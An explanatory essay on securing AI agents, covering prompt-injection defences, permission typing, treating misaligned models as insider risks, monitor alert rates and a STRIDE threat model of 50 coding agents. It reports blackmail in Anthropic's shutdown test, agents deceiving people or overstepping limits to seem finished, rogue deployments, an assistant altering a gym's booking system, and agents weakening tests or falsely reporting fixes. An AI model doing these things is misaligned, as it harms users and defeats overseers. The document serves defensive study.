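Shkolnikov's design ranks the system's inputs by where they come from. The operator's instructions rank highest, then the user's request, then retrieved documents, and then results from tools and the web. A monitor, which is ordinary code, follows fixed rules:

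- The system performs the task set by the highest-ranking source.
- Anything computed from several inputs gets the lowest of their ranks. With ranks *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the result has rank min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it have a combined rank of at least *t*, a threshold that the operator sets.

Whereas the \*-property protects secrets, these rules keep untrusted text from gaining influence over decisions above its rank.

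There are finitely many ranks, so a computer can check every case up to a given size. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a low-ranking input changed the task or authorised an action. Taking a minimum never raises a rank, so the result extends to chains of any length. Because the calculation doesn't involve the model, the proof holds even if a supplier secretly trained the model to misbehave, as long as the operator, the monitor and the software that carries out actions are sound.

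What the model writes is another matter. Before answering, the system has the model strip commands out of the lower-ranking text, and then labels each piece with its rank. Shkolnikov measured how often an unmodified Gemma 4 26B resisted instructions hidden in that text:

| What Shkolnikov examined | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking input changes the task or authorises an action | Never | Proof |
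| Model resists hidden instructions, no defence | 27% | Measurement |
| Model resists hidden instructions, with the defence | 94% | Measurement |
| The same, when attackers adapt to the defence | 87% (95% interval 70% to 95%) | Measurement |
| Quality on ordinary tasks, relative to no defence | 0.96 | Measurement |

In one failure, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, but the model followed a hidden instruction and wrote a haiku. The attacker changed the answer but did not gain permission to do anything.

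The measured figures apply to one model and to attacks from outside. They provide no assurance about a misaligned model, because the defence relies on that model to clean the text and obey the labels. This leaves a large gap in protection for an email assistant. The monitor can ensure that a stranger's email never authorises a reply, but the model controls the content of any reply the user authorises.

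### What "holds for any model" covers

Let *G* be the set of effects that the granted tokens permit, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. TACIT's guarantee about actions then has the form

for every program *p*: if the compiler accepts *p*, then effects(*p*) ⊆ *G*.

This guarantee covers all programs, so it holds regardless of who or what wrote them. A more skilful or more hostile model can only submit different programs. Secrets have a similar guarantee, a form of noninterference, under which changing the contents of a wrapper doesn't change anything the main model can read. Odersky and colleagues exclude covert channels, such as how long a pure function takes to run.

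The guarantee does not ensure that results are true or useful. The main model could write a program that compares the wrong two contracts, or one that ignores them and prints a made-up summary, and the compiler would accept either. Zhao and colleagues write that "well-typed is not correct" and that people still need to review or test the results.

It also doesn't cover harm within *G*. Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful prompt injection must either send private data somewhere unauthorised or use a permission the agent was never given. That seems too strong, because an agent with permission to pay bills could pay the wrong person without leaking anything or exceeding its permissions.

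The condition "if the compiler accepts" also relies on the compiler being correct, since a bug could make it accept a program it should reject. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". According to an early version of the instructions in lampepfl's *TACIT* repository, TACIT enforced safe mode by searching programs for forbidden patterns, which catches only the patterns somebody has listed. A later version turns on the compiler's own safe mode by default but still describes it as experimental.

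The library is part of the trusted computing base too. Its developers can mark a component as safe even though it uses features Scala otherwise forbids, and they must verify its safety themselves. The compiler's checks do not cover what an outside command does once a program launches it. The type system ensures that the local model receives no tokens, but it cannot show that the service running the model discards the data it reads. TACIT accepts any model service with a compatible interface, so an operator could connect a remote one by mistake.

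Finally, *G* may be too large. If an operator gives the contract agent access to the whole disk and every website, the compiler will correctly enforce permissions that prevent very little.

### Who writes the permissions, and at what cost

People have to decide what *G* contains, and in TACIT three groups do this. Specialists in Scala write the shared library, including the wrapper and the connection to the local model. Odersky and colleagues put the library at about 1,000 lines, written once for all agents. Developers then describe the tools for each field of work, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and the shop. For each deployment, an operator chooses the folders, websites and commands the agent may use and lists the secret files.

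The last job, marking where secret files are kept, requires the least programming but is probably the easiest to get wrong. TACIT wraps only files in locations the operator has marked as secret. A later version of its instructions, reproduced on Glama's *TACIT* page, includes a default list of common locations for passwords and keys, but the list doesn't include a folder of contracts. If nobody adds the folder, the agent reads the contracts as plain text and the cloud service receives them.

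Those instructions also warn that the wrapper protects "confidentiality, not integrity". Unless the operator changes a setting, the agent can overwrite a secret file that it cannot read. The operator must also switch off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because TACIT checks only the programs that go through it.

Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could draft the descriptions of tools, since people review them before the agent starts. A description that leaves out a token removes the compiler's check on that tool, so a distrusted model that drafts its own permissions is back in the trusted computing base unless the reviewer would notice the omission.

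LACUNA requires finer decisions, because the developer chooses the tokens for every gap. The compiler enforces those choices but cannot work out which permissions a task needs. Shkolnikov's operator has less to write, only a ranking of sources and a threshold for each kind of action. The proof extends to any finite ranking, but the defence for text needs new tuning and measurements whenever the model or the ranking changes.

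For the email assistant, the policy could be a few lines long. Scala's documentation sketches a mail function that shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. The function can use the real mail service, which the agent's code can reach only through the function. No model could then send a message without the user's approval, provided the function is correct and is the only route to the mail service. However, the user has to read every message, and Odersky and colleagues note that people who face many such requests tend to stop paying attention to them.

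## What harm can a model do with access it was properly given?

A model can do harm without breaking any access rule. Source tags, permission tokens and approval steps all limit what it can reach, but a useful model needs access to something, and it can do damage with that access. For example, a user who has to approve each email can catch messages that look wrong, if they are still reading them, but may approve a harmful message that looks right. Employers have the same problem with their staff and call it insider risk.

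### Harm through authorised access

The US National Insider Threat Task Force defined an insider threat in 2012 as the danger that someone will use "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces this definition to two elements: the insider has authorised access to something valuable and does something damaging, intentionally or not. One of the paper's human examples is a network engineer who legitimately controlled San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it.

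Writing to the wrong Sam would be unwitting harm, while archiving the difficult messages and reporting a clear inbox would be closer to witting. The email assistant could do either with only the permissions its user granted. Because the definition doesn't require intent, an engineer can apply it to a model without deciding whether models have intentions.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider more narrowly, as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The UK's national authority for personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it began to count anyone with authorised access or knowledge as an insider. Under the broader definition, an AI assistant with a login is an insider even if it never misbehaves.

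*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a poll of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix. The headline could mean that companies have seen agents misbehave, or only that their agents have logins.

### Apollo Research's memorandum

In a memorandum published by Apollo Research in June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues urge the US government to treat models in sensitive settings as possible sources of insider risk. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

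Pistillo and colleagues first consider the access that models already have. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data, and other models run on classified networks. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to search for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. A model doing that work could learn where the defences are weak, and such knowledge, like access, makes human insiders dangerous.

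The paper matches misbehaviour that researchers have seen in tests to the government's categories of insider incident. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders would be leaking if the information were classified. A model that tampers with a task would be committing sabotage, and one that copies its own weights elsewhere might be stealing government property. Models in tests have also lied about their actions and covertly tried to use forbidden tools. Mistakes also count, including accidental disclosures ("spills").

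The last point in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* is that American rules on insiders don't mention models; most refer to "a person" or "personnel". Apollo Research's web version of the paper gives three examples: section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act, Department of Defense Instruction 5205.16, and the security manual for government contractors. An agency could follow all three without ever examining its AI agents.

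Pistillo and colleagues add that models may therefore pose a higher risk than staff, for whom insider programmes already exist. This claim is less convincing, because an agent outside the insider rules may still fall under other safeguards. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, lists several, including the Pentagon's tests and evaluations of AI systems, but she objects that none of them covers whether a system with trusted access still deserves it. Testers check whether a system performs as specified, and cyber security staff check whether an outsider has broken in.

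The memorandum makes three recommendations:

- Test models adversarially, in conditions that resemble the particular job they will do.
- Monitor them continuously once they are at work, and promptly report and block misaligned actions.
- Add safeguards that prevent harm from models that get past the tests and the monitoring.

Agencies should also decide beforehand which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how they would withdraw that access. Apollo Research does adversarial testing itself, so it is unsurprising that it lists such testing first, but the advice is still sensible.

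### From tests to ordinary use

Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so when deployed. The best-known test, for example, was set in a fictional company. As Graves recounts, Anthropic gave Claude control of the company's email account in June 2025. Claude read that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

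Researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in an office. The result also changes with training. In May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic now attributes the original behaviour to the many stories in the training text about AI systems resisting shutdown.

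METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has better evidence about ordinary use. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. METR collected incidents from the companies' published reports, from private disclosures and from its own difficult test tasks. It relied on these more than on staged demonstrations of misalignment, which it gave little weight.

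On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a model that misuses its access to complete a task, or appear to, than for one that misuses it to gain power.

METR also concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The assessment covered February and March 2026, so its findings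 about what agents could not do are the most likely to be out of date.

Incidents in ordinary products have been more mundane. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to an assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The user had asked only for a booking, but the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change.

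### Are models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders?

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that staff pose. This is fair as a description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it. But an insider programme also has to detect and deter insiders, and the differences between models and staff matter for both.

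Graves notes that models, unlike human insiders, don't betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Investigators care about such motives partly because they leave traces, such as unexplained wealth, but a model has no bank account to examine. A financial investigation helped to catch Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and lived far beyond his visible means, even though he had passed his polygraph tests.

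Developers can pause a model, copy its weights, study its training data and test it at scale, but an employer can do none of this to an officer. Anthropic has also built a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one case Graves describes, a model cheated on a training task, and the tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is imperfect, but employers have nothing comparable for their staff.

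Vetting a model is faster than vetting a person, but the results are harder to interpret. Martin and Mercer point out that criminal records, debts and suspicious associates have no direct equivalent for models. The nearest substitutes are test results, the developer's documentation and an assessment of the training data. A tester with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day, while forming a reliable view of a person takes far longer. However, a model that knows it is being tested can change its behaviour to pass. Anthropic's tool suggested that two of the company's models more often believed they were being tested than they admitted.

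Vetting also goes out of date when a developer updates the model. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original deployment. Graves recommends rechecking models periodically, as agencies do with cleared officers, and whenever the training process or the model's job changes.

The deterrents that work on staff may hardly work on a model. Staff who steal secrets risk their jobs and their freedom. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the matching sanction for an AI system, but they would aim deterrent messages at outsiders who might try to recruit the system rather than at the system itself. In April 2025, they thought a model unlikely to turn hostile solely because it was about to be decommissioned. Two months later, in Anthropic's artificial scenario, the prospect of a shutdown triggered the blackmail, so an employer can't count on the threat of shutdown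 to produce good behaviour.

All copies of a model share one set of weights, so misconduct by one copy is evidence about the rest. This helps investigators, who could infer little about a company's other clerks from one dishonest clerk, because people differ in character. But suspending the model is also more disruptive than suspending one clerk. It may stop a whole department's work, which gives managers a reason to explain the first incident away.

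Finally, agents are fast. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents' identities, warns that their speed and scale can far exceed those of people. Pogorelec reports an average of 15 hours for detection and response in the Trellix survey. An agent acting every ten seconds would complete 5,400 actions in that time. A programme that relies on catching insiders after their first offence would therefore protect much less against an agent than against a human insider.

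The comparison with staff is therefore a good reason to limit a model's access and keep checking its conduct, but it does not reliably show which checks will work. This criticism does not undermine the memorandum's recommendations, because none of them depends on models and staff being alike.

### An account for the agent

Anyone investigating an insider first needs to know who did what. If the assistant logs in with its user's password, the mail server's records cannot show which of them acted. NIST says that users now commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that this makes it unclear who is accountable. The problem is worst in areas such as finance and health care, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later.

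NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the user or system that operates it. A record could then show that the assistant deleted a file while acting for Maria. Existing standards can provide much of this. With OAuth 2.0, a common standard for delegating access, Maria can let the assistant read her mail without giving it her password. The mail service gives the assistant a token, which might let it read mail but not delete it, and might expire within the hour. NIST prefers narrow, short-lived tokens because anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it.

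Governments are starting to address how AI agents are identified and authorized. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) opened a NIST project in February. The project drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already tells government bodies to assign every agent a unique identity with its own role and access privileges.

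Identifying the agent is harder in consumer products. If Maria's assistant shops online under her login, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart, and it doesn't control how the assistant identifies itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an association of leading AI developers, lists identity among the open problems. Existing standards are designed for an application that behaves predictably and a single authenticated principal, and neither describes an agent that acts for one person and passes parts of the job to other agents.

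If 50 copies of an assistant share one account, the log shows which account took an action but not which copy. Giving each copy its own credentials, which expire when it finishes, would solve that, but there would be many more credentials to manage.

Giving an agent its own identity lets an administrator suspend it without locking Maria out of her mailbox, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing its permissions.

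### What AI control assumes

AI control aims to keep a system safe even if its model is trying to cause harm. Engineers can take this approach without believing that their model is misaligned. They ask whether their safeguards would be enough if it were, while still trying to get useful work from it. They don't count safeguards that depend on the model's cooperation, such as its honest reports on its own work.

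Designs against prompt injection address a different danger, text from outside. The Frontier Model Forum discusses one such proposal, that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads only the company's own files and can email outsiders complies, because it never sees untrusted content. But if the model has acquired a harmful goal in training, it can still email the files to anyone. AI control is meant to cover that case, and it is also broader than Lampson's confinement problem, which concerned leaks, because a model can also do harm by doing its job badly.

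AI companies differ in how far they treat their models as untrusted. A Frontier Model Forum brief says that agents inside an organisation "can also potentially pose insider threats", and that an agent can cause harm by carrying out a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend. But the brief is mostly about attacks, and says only that the same safeguards may also help against accidental harm. It also uses "misaligned" loosely, to include actions caused by prompt injection. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a June 2026 Google roadmap that treats the company's internal agents as potential "insider threats". But most of the events that Google's prototype monitor flagged in a million coding tasks did not stem from adversarial intent.

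*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate [ASD], 2026), written with international partners, treats risks from an agent's behaviour separately from those from its privileges. When it announced the guidance in May, ASD (2026) told organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

### Harm that the permissions allow

ASD's separation of behaviour from privileges makes sense because some harmful behaviour involves no excess privilege. An access rule can be written as a function

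*A*(principal, action, object) → allow or deny.

Suppose the assistant is allowed to write to the file that holds Maria's daily summary. Whether the summary is faithful or misleading, the request has the same principal, action and object, so *A* must either allow both or refuse both. To tell them apart, a person or program must check the result by comparing the summary with the mailbox.

At least four kinds of harm are out of reach of access rules for this reason.

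| Harm | What the email assistant might do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly poor work | Send the accountant a polite reply that doesn't answer the question | Reading a sample of replies beside the original questions |
| Misleading advice | Tell Maria that a supplier's harsh payment terms are standard | Asking someone who knows the trade |
| Persuasion of reviewers | Explain convincingly why a doubtful payment needs no further checks | Deciding from the invoice and contract instead of the explanation |
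| Selective omission | Leave a customer's complaint out of the daily summary | Comparing the summary with the mailbox |

Omission is the hardest of these to notice, because every sentence in the summary can be true. Graves imagines an intelligence analyst opening a morning brief that an agent has prepared from classified reports. The brief is well organised and cites the right sources, but the agent has left out the reports it treated as noise, and the analyst reasons carefully from what remains. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI co-workers would help the agency's analysts to "draft key judgments".

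Her human comparison is Kim Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of Britain's MI6 while spying for the Soviet Union. He stole secrets, and he could also influence how British and American intelligence understood the Soviet Union. Her second example is a failure that didn't require a traitor. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israeli intelligence discounted reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations because it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority. A model could likewise distort a brief because it has a goal of its own or because it absorbed a bias from its training text, and the brief would look the same to the analyst in either case.

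Misleading advice is most dangerous from a source that is usually right. Martin and Mercer observe that people may trust a reliable model more than an error-prone one, and so miss a single very damaging falsehood. They cite an experiment in which a model at a simulated firm traded on an insider tip, knowing that management disapproved, and consistently hid its reasons from its manager. They doubt that the model intended to deceive as a person would, but the manager would have been misinformed either way.

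Persuasion weakens human approval, the safeguard people most often fall back on. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's account of the evidence has to trust the agent. OWASP's list for agents describes operators who approved harmful actions because of a polished explanation. Martin and Mercer add that a model might talk a systems manager into giving it more access by saying it can't do its work otherwise.

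Checking every result would often cost as much as doing the work, so most organisations would check a sample. If a reviewer examines a random fraction *f* of the outputs, and *k* of all the outputs are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

A reviewer who checks a 5% sample has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 misleading summaries, but only a 5% chance of seeing a misleading summary if there is just one. Sampling can therefore uncover a repeated problem but will usually miss a single incident. Limits on access can block a single payment to a stranger but don't stop a model from regularly leaving out complaints, so an organisation worried about both kinds of harm needs both sampling and access limits.

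The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad output. Bad outputs are easiest to recognise in work like programming, where tests can show whether the code does its job. A reviewer may have to go back to the raw reports to learn that an intelligence brief omitted something important. METR found agents strongest at tasks where progress is easy to verify and significantly weaker at strategic judgment, so agents may be worst at the work that is hardest to check.

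Finding the fault doesn't undo the harm either. Graves asks what happens if officials learn only six months later that an agent has distorted some of their analysis. The developer can correct the model, but the agency must work out which judgments relied on that analysis and reopen them. It can do so only if it kept records of what each agent read and which documents the agent helped write.

### One harmful action in 10,000

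Many organisations will also want software that watches what agents do and alerts a person to suspicious actions. How useful the alerts are depends heavily on how rare harm is. Take 10,000 actions, of which one is harmful, and a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
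| Harmful actions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Harmless actions | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |

The reviewer gets about 101 alerts, and about 100 of them are false alarms. The probability that a given alert is genuine is

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%,

or roughly one in 106. People who hear that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions tend to expect most of its alerts to be right. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the harmful actions were to begin with.

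If the monitor caught every harmful action, the proportion of genuine alerts would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, nearly 9% of its alerts would be genuine. For half of its alerts to be genuine, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

The monitor is still worth having, because the reviewer reads 101 actions instead of 10,000. But at five minutes per alert, the review takes more than eight hours for every 10,000 actions. Shutting an agent down at every alert would nearly always interrupt harmless work. A single alert is also not proof that the model is misaligned.

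People who review alerts can stop paying attention, as can users who must approve every email. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals given without thought create only an illusion of oversight. If a reviewer who has seen 100 false alarms dismisses half of the genuine alerts, the share of harmful actions stopped falls from 95% to 47.5%, even though the monitor still flags 95% of them.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that people might step in only for actions that are consequential, sensitive or uncertain, while routine steps go ahead. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 actions could do serious or irreversible damage, and the harmful one is among them. A reviewer who checked alerts from only those 500 would see about five false alarms instead of 100, and could give each alert proper attention. Tight permissions make this easier, because an agent that can do fewer dangerous things takes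 fewer actions that need watching.

However, someone has to decide in advance which actions belong in the 500, and they would probably not have included removing a name from a gym's waiting list.

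## Which threats appear when the same system is analysed both ways?

An organisation that wants people to check only an agent's dangerous actions must first identify those actions. One way is to apply STRIDE to the same system twice, treating the model as an asset in one pass and as an untrusted principal in the other. The example below, including the company and all its figures, is invented.

### A company with 50 coding agents

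A company uses 50 agents to fix bugs in its software. They all run the same model, which the company downloaded, tuned on its private code and keeps on its own machines. Each bug goes through these steps:

1. A developer gives the bug report to the agent program, the ordinary code that runs the model and carries out its requests.
2. The model reads the relevant code in the repository, where the company keeps its software, and writes a proposed change.
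3. If the change needs packages (ready-made pieces of code), the agent gets them from a package server. The server copies packages from public sites. Agents can also upload packages they have built, so that other agents can reuse them.
4. A test runner executes the changed code. It takes passwords from a secrets store to log in to the services that the tests need.
5. A human reviewer reads the change and the agent's explanation of it, then accepts or rejects the change.

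The agent program records each step in a log store.

On a data flow diagram, the developer and the reviewer are rectangles. The agent program, the model, the package server and the test runner are circles, and the three stores (repository, secrets and logs) are parallel lines. Six of the eight connections link the agent program to the developer, the model, the repository, the package server, the test runner and the log store. The other two link the test runner to the secrets store and the reviewer to the repository.

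This diagram is fairly small, with 17 elements. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) puts the typical range at 10 to 150. The count is low partly because one agent stands for all 50. Hernan and colleagues allow engineers to merge similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside the same trust boundary.

### The asset pass

For the asset pass, the engineer draws the trust boundary around the whole company and assumes that the attacker is outside it. The engineer then goes through the diagram one element at a time. STRIDE assigns six questions to each running program, three to each store and each connection, and two to each outside party. Shostack adds repudiation for logs, because an attacker may want to delete them. The total is

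4 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 1 + 8 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 62 questions.

The main work is deciding which threats matter, because many of the questions don't reveal a meaningful one. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says that many or most of them aren't meaningful. For example, if anyone may use a service, it hardly matters that a caller could give a false name.

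In the invented example, 13 threats remain. Some are attacks on the model, such as stealing its weights or corrupting the examples the company tunes it on. The rest are attacks on the parts of the system around it.

### The principal pass

For the principal pass, the engineer moves the trust boundary to surround the model and redraws the model as a rectangle. The agent program stays on the trusted side because it is ordinary code that the company can inspect. Other engineers might draw a wider boundary. *Parallax* (2026), a design in which a separate layer validates an agent's proposed actions, treats the agent's whole process and any further agents it starts as untrusted.

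Once the model is redrawn as a rectangle, an engineer repeating the element-by-element method would ask only two of the six questions about it, four fewer than before. Shostack never claimed that the chart of questions suits everyone, and he suggests that another organisation might add "information disclosure by external entity", which is one of the questions an engineer would want to ask about an untrusted model.

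It is simpler to go through the connections instead, because the model can affect other things only through them. For each of the eight connections and each of the six letters, the engineer tries to complete the sentence "Through this connection, the model could…", which makes 48 sentences in total. Some connections are indirect. For example, the model has no direct connection to the secrets store, but the test runner does, and the test runner executes code that the model wrote.

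A STRIDE analysis doesn't have to find a threat for each of the six letters. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied STRIDE to three trust boundaries in OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and only four of the letters produced a category of threat.

*Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's talk on securing agents, recommends a similar exercise. The engineer treats every agent as an adversary with "two faces", one that goes rogue and one that an attacker has hijacked, and writes a short story about what each wants. The sentence used here says "could" instead of "wants", so the engineer doesn't have to guess the model's intentions. This also avoids a problem in the checklist of language model threats in *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), which is that people attribute human traits or intent to the model and then expect it to behave like a person.

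The engineer must also stop drawing all 50 agents as one. That made sense when they shared a trust boundary, but now each has its own. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the crossing from one agent to another among the key trust boundaries. The engineer only needs to draw two agents to show what one could do to another.

### The two lists together

The table combines both passes. "Source changes" means that the threat appears in both passes, but a different party causes it in each. For each new threat, the table also lists the ground for distrust that would most readily produce it.

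| Type | Model as an asset | Model as an untrusted principal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider files a bug report in a developer's name. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
| Spoofing | An outsider's server poses as the model and receives private code. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
| Spoofing | – | An agent submits a change under another agent's name. | New: joint action |
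| Tampering | An outsider alters or replaces the weights. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
| Tampering | An outsider corrupts the examples for tuning the model. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
| Tampering | An outsider puts harmful code in a package. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
| Tampering | An outsider hides instructions in a bug report. | An agent leaves instructions in a file that another agent reads. | Source changes |
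| Tampering | – | An agent weakens a test so that its own change passes. | New: own ends |
| Tampering | – | An agent adds an unsafe package because a bug report recommends it. | New: steering |
| Repudiation | An outsider deletes log entries. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
| Repudiation | – | An agent reports that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. | New: own ends |
| Information disclosure | An outsider steals the weights. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
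| Information disclosure | An outsider recovers private code by querying the tuned model. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
| Information disclosure | An outsider obtains passwords from the secrets store. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
| Information disclosure | – | An agent sends private code out of the company through a connection it is allowed to use. | New: steering |
| Information disclosure | – | An agent copies a password into a log or a proposed change. | New: error |
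| Denial of service | An outsider overloads the model with requests. | – | Missed by the principal pass |
| Denial of service | An outsider floods the test runner with jobs. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
| Denial of service | – | The agents together submit more changes than the reviewer can read. | New: joint action |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider exploits a flaw in the agent program to gain its permissions. | An agent does so. | Source changes |
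| Elevation of privilege | – | An agent's code does damage with permissions that the test runner has and the agent lacks. | New: error |
| Elevation of privilege | – | An agent loosens the settings that restrict agents. | New: own ends |
| Elevation of privilege | – | Changes that pass review separately combine to do something the reviewer would have rejected. | New: joint action |

The asset pass found 13 threats and the principal pass found 17; seven threats were on both lists. The example was built to illustrate the method, and a second look at any diagram will usually turn up something new, so these numbers don't show that the principal pass is better. A fairer test would compare the principal pass with a second asset pass by a different team.

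### Threats that change their source

A threat already listed for an outsider is worth listing again if an agent could cause it, because the two may need different safeguards. An outsider who wants to put harmful code in a package must first get access to the package server, whereas the agents already have permission to upload packages. Stronger passwords would help against the outsider but not against the agents. The company would need another safeguard for the agents, such as having a person approve each package before anyone else can install it.

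The agent program also has to meet a higher standard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. The paper compares this to an operating system, which has to safely handle any request from a hostile program. An agent program written for a cooperative model might assume that file names are always sensible.

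### Threats that the principal pass misses

All six missed threats are things outsiders do, either to the model or by impersonating it. The principal pass covers only what the model could do, so it misses theft of the weights. Distrusting the model makes one of the six, replacement of the weights, less serious, because the safeguards around the model never depended on the original weights and should still work. But the company would lose just as much if someone stole the weights.

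Published threat models often have the opposite gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five classes of adversary: outside attackers, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders such as developers, and compromised services. The model isn't one of them. An engineer working only from these classes would find most of the threats in the asset column but could easily miss much of the other column.

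### Why the asset pass left out ten threats

Many of the new threats could have more than one cause. An agent might send private code out of the company by mistake, because it followed instructions in an outsider's text, or for a purpose of its own. The table lists this threat under steering because an outsider has the clearest reason to want the code, but another engineer could reasonably classify it differently.

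**Error.** The asset pass missed the damage that an agent's code could do in the test runner because the agent program and the test runner are both inside the company's boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar connection in their own example. A strict theorist would ignore it because the engineer trusts everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They compromise by recommending less effort on it than on more exposed connections. Once the boundary surrounds the model, the connection between the agent program and the test runner carries code from an untrusted party, so it deserves as much attention as any other. A badly written test could delete a database even without any ill will.

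Both passes find **steering**, in which an outsider hides instructions in a bug report. The asset pass stops once the model no longer follows its developer's instructions, because the harm to the asset is then complete. The principal pass also covers what the misdirected model could do through each connection, such as adding an unsafe package or sending out private code.

**Own ends.** An agent that weakens a test is using a permission it needs, because fixing a bug often involves changing a test. An engineer looking for tampering would pass over this, since tampering normally means changing something without permission. The false report of a fix fits repudiation better, since Hernan and colleagues say that repudiation "is about lying". It is also the best supported of the three threats under this heading, because METR found that agents routinely deceived people to appear to have finished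 hard tasks. The prompts on hallucination and over-reliance in *PHANTOM-B* might also lead an engineer to it, but none of the checklist's eight prompts covers a model with ends of its own.

**Threats from joint action** did not appear when one agent represented all 50. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in STRIDE, which is that nobody can yet show that components individually immune to a threat remain immune when they work together. Schneider gives the example of a customer service system with four agents. An attacker's message passes from the agent that talks to customers to the one that can change accounts, and the supervising agent logs the result as legitimate because all the agents followed the protocol.

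The reviewer's place in the diagram also affects how the analysis finds the overload threat. The reviewer is drawn as a rectangle, which marks an external entity, and STRIDE doesn't list denial of service as a threat to external entities. The analyst still finds the threat by checking the reviewer's connections.

*ASTRIDE* (2025), a tool that automates threat modelling for agents, adds a seventh letter to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The extra letter could remind engineers to look for such attacks, but it wasn't needed to classify the ten new threats here. Each fits one of the original six letters, though some fit loosely. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology" when a threat could go under two letters, and *PHANTOM-B* likewise offers its letters as prompts instead of categories.

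### How many agents can reach one another?

The package server deserves a closer look because all 50 agents can read from it and write to it. Any agent could leave something there that any other agent picks up. With *n* agents, the number of pairs that one shared writable store links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2,

which for 50 agents is 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. If each agent had its own store, no pairs would be linked this way. The company could also divide the agents into groups.

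| Arrangement | Linked pairs |
|---|---|
| One store for all 50 agents | 1,225 |
| Five stores, each for 10 agents | 225 |
| 25 stores, each for two agents | 25 |
| 50 separate stores | 0 |

The number of links grows much faster than the number of agents. Adding a 51st agent to the single store creates 50 more links, while giving it a store of its own creates none.

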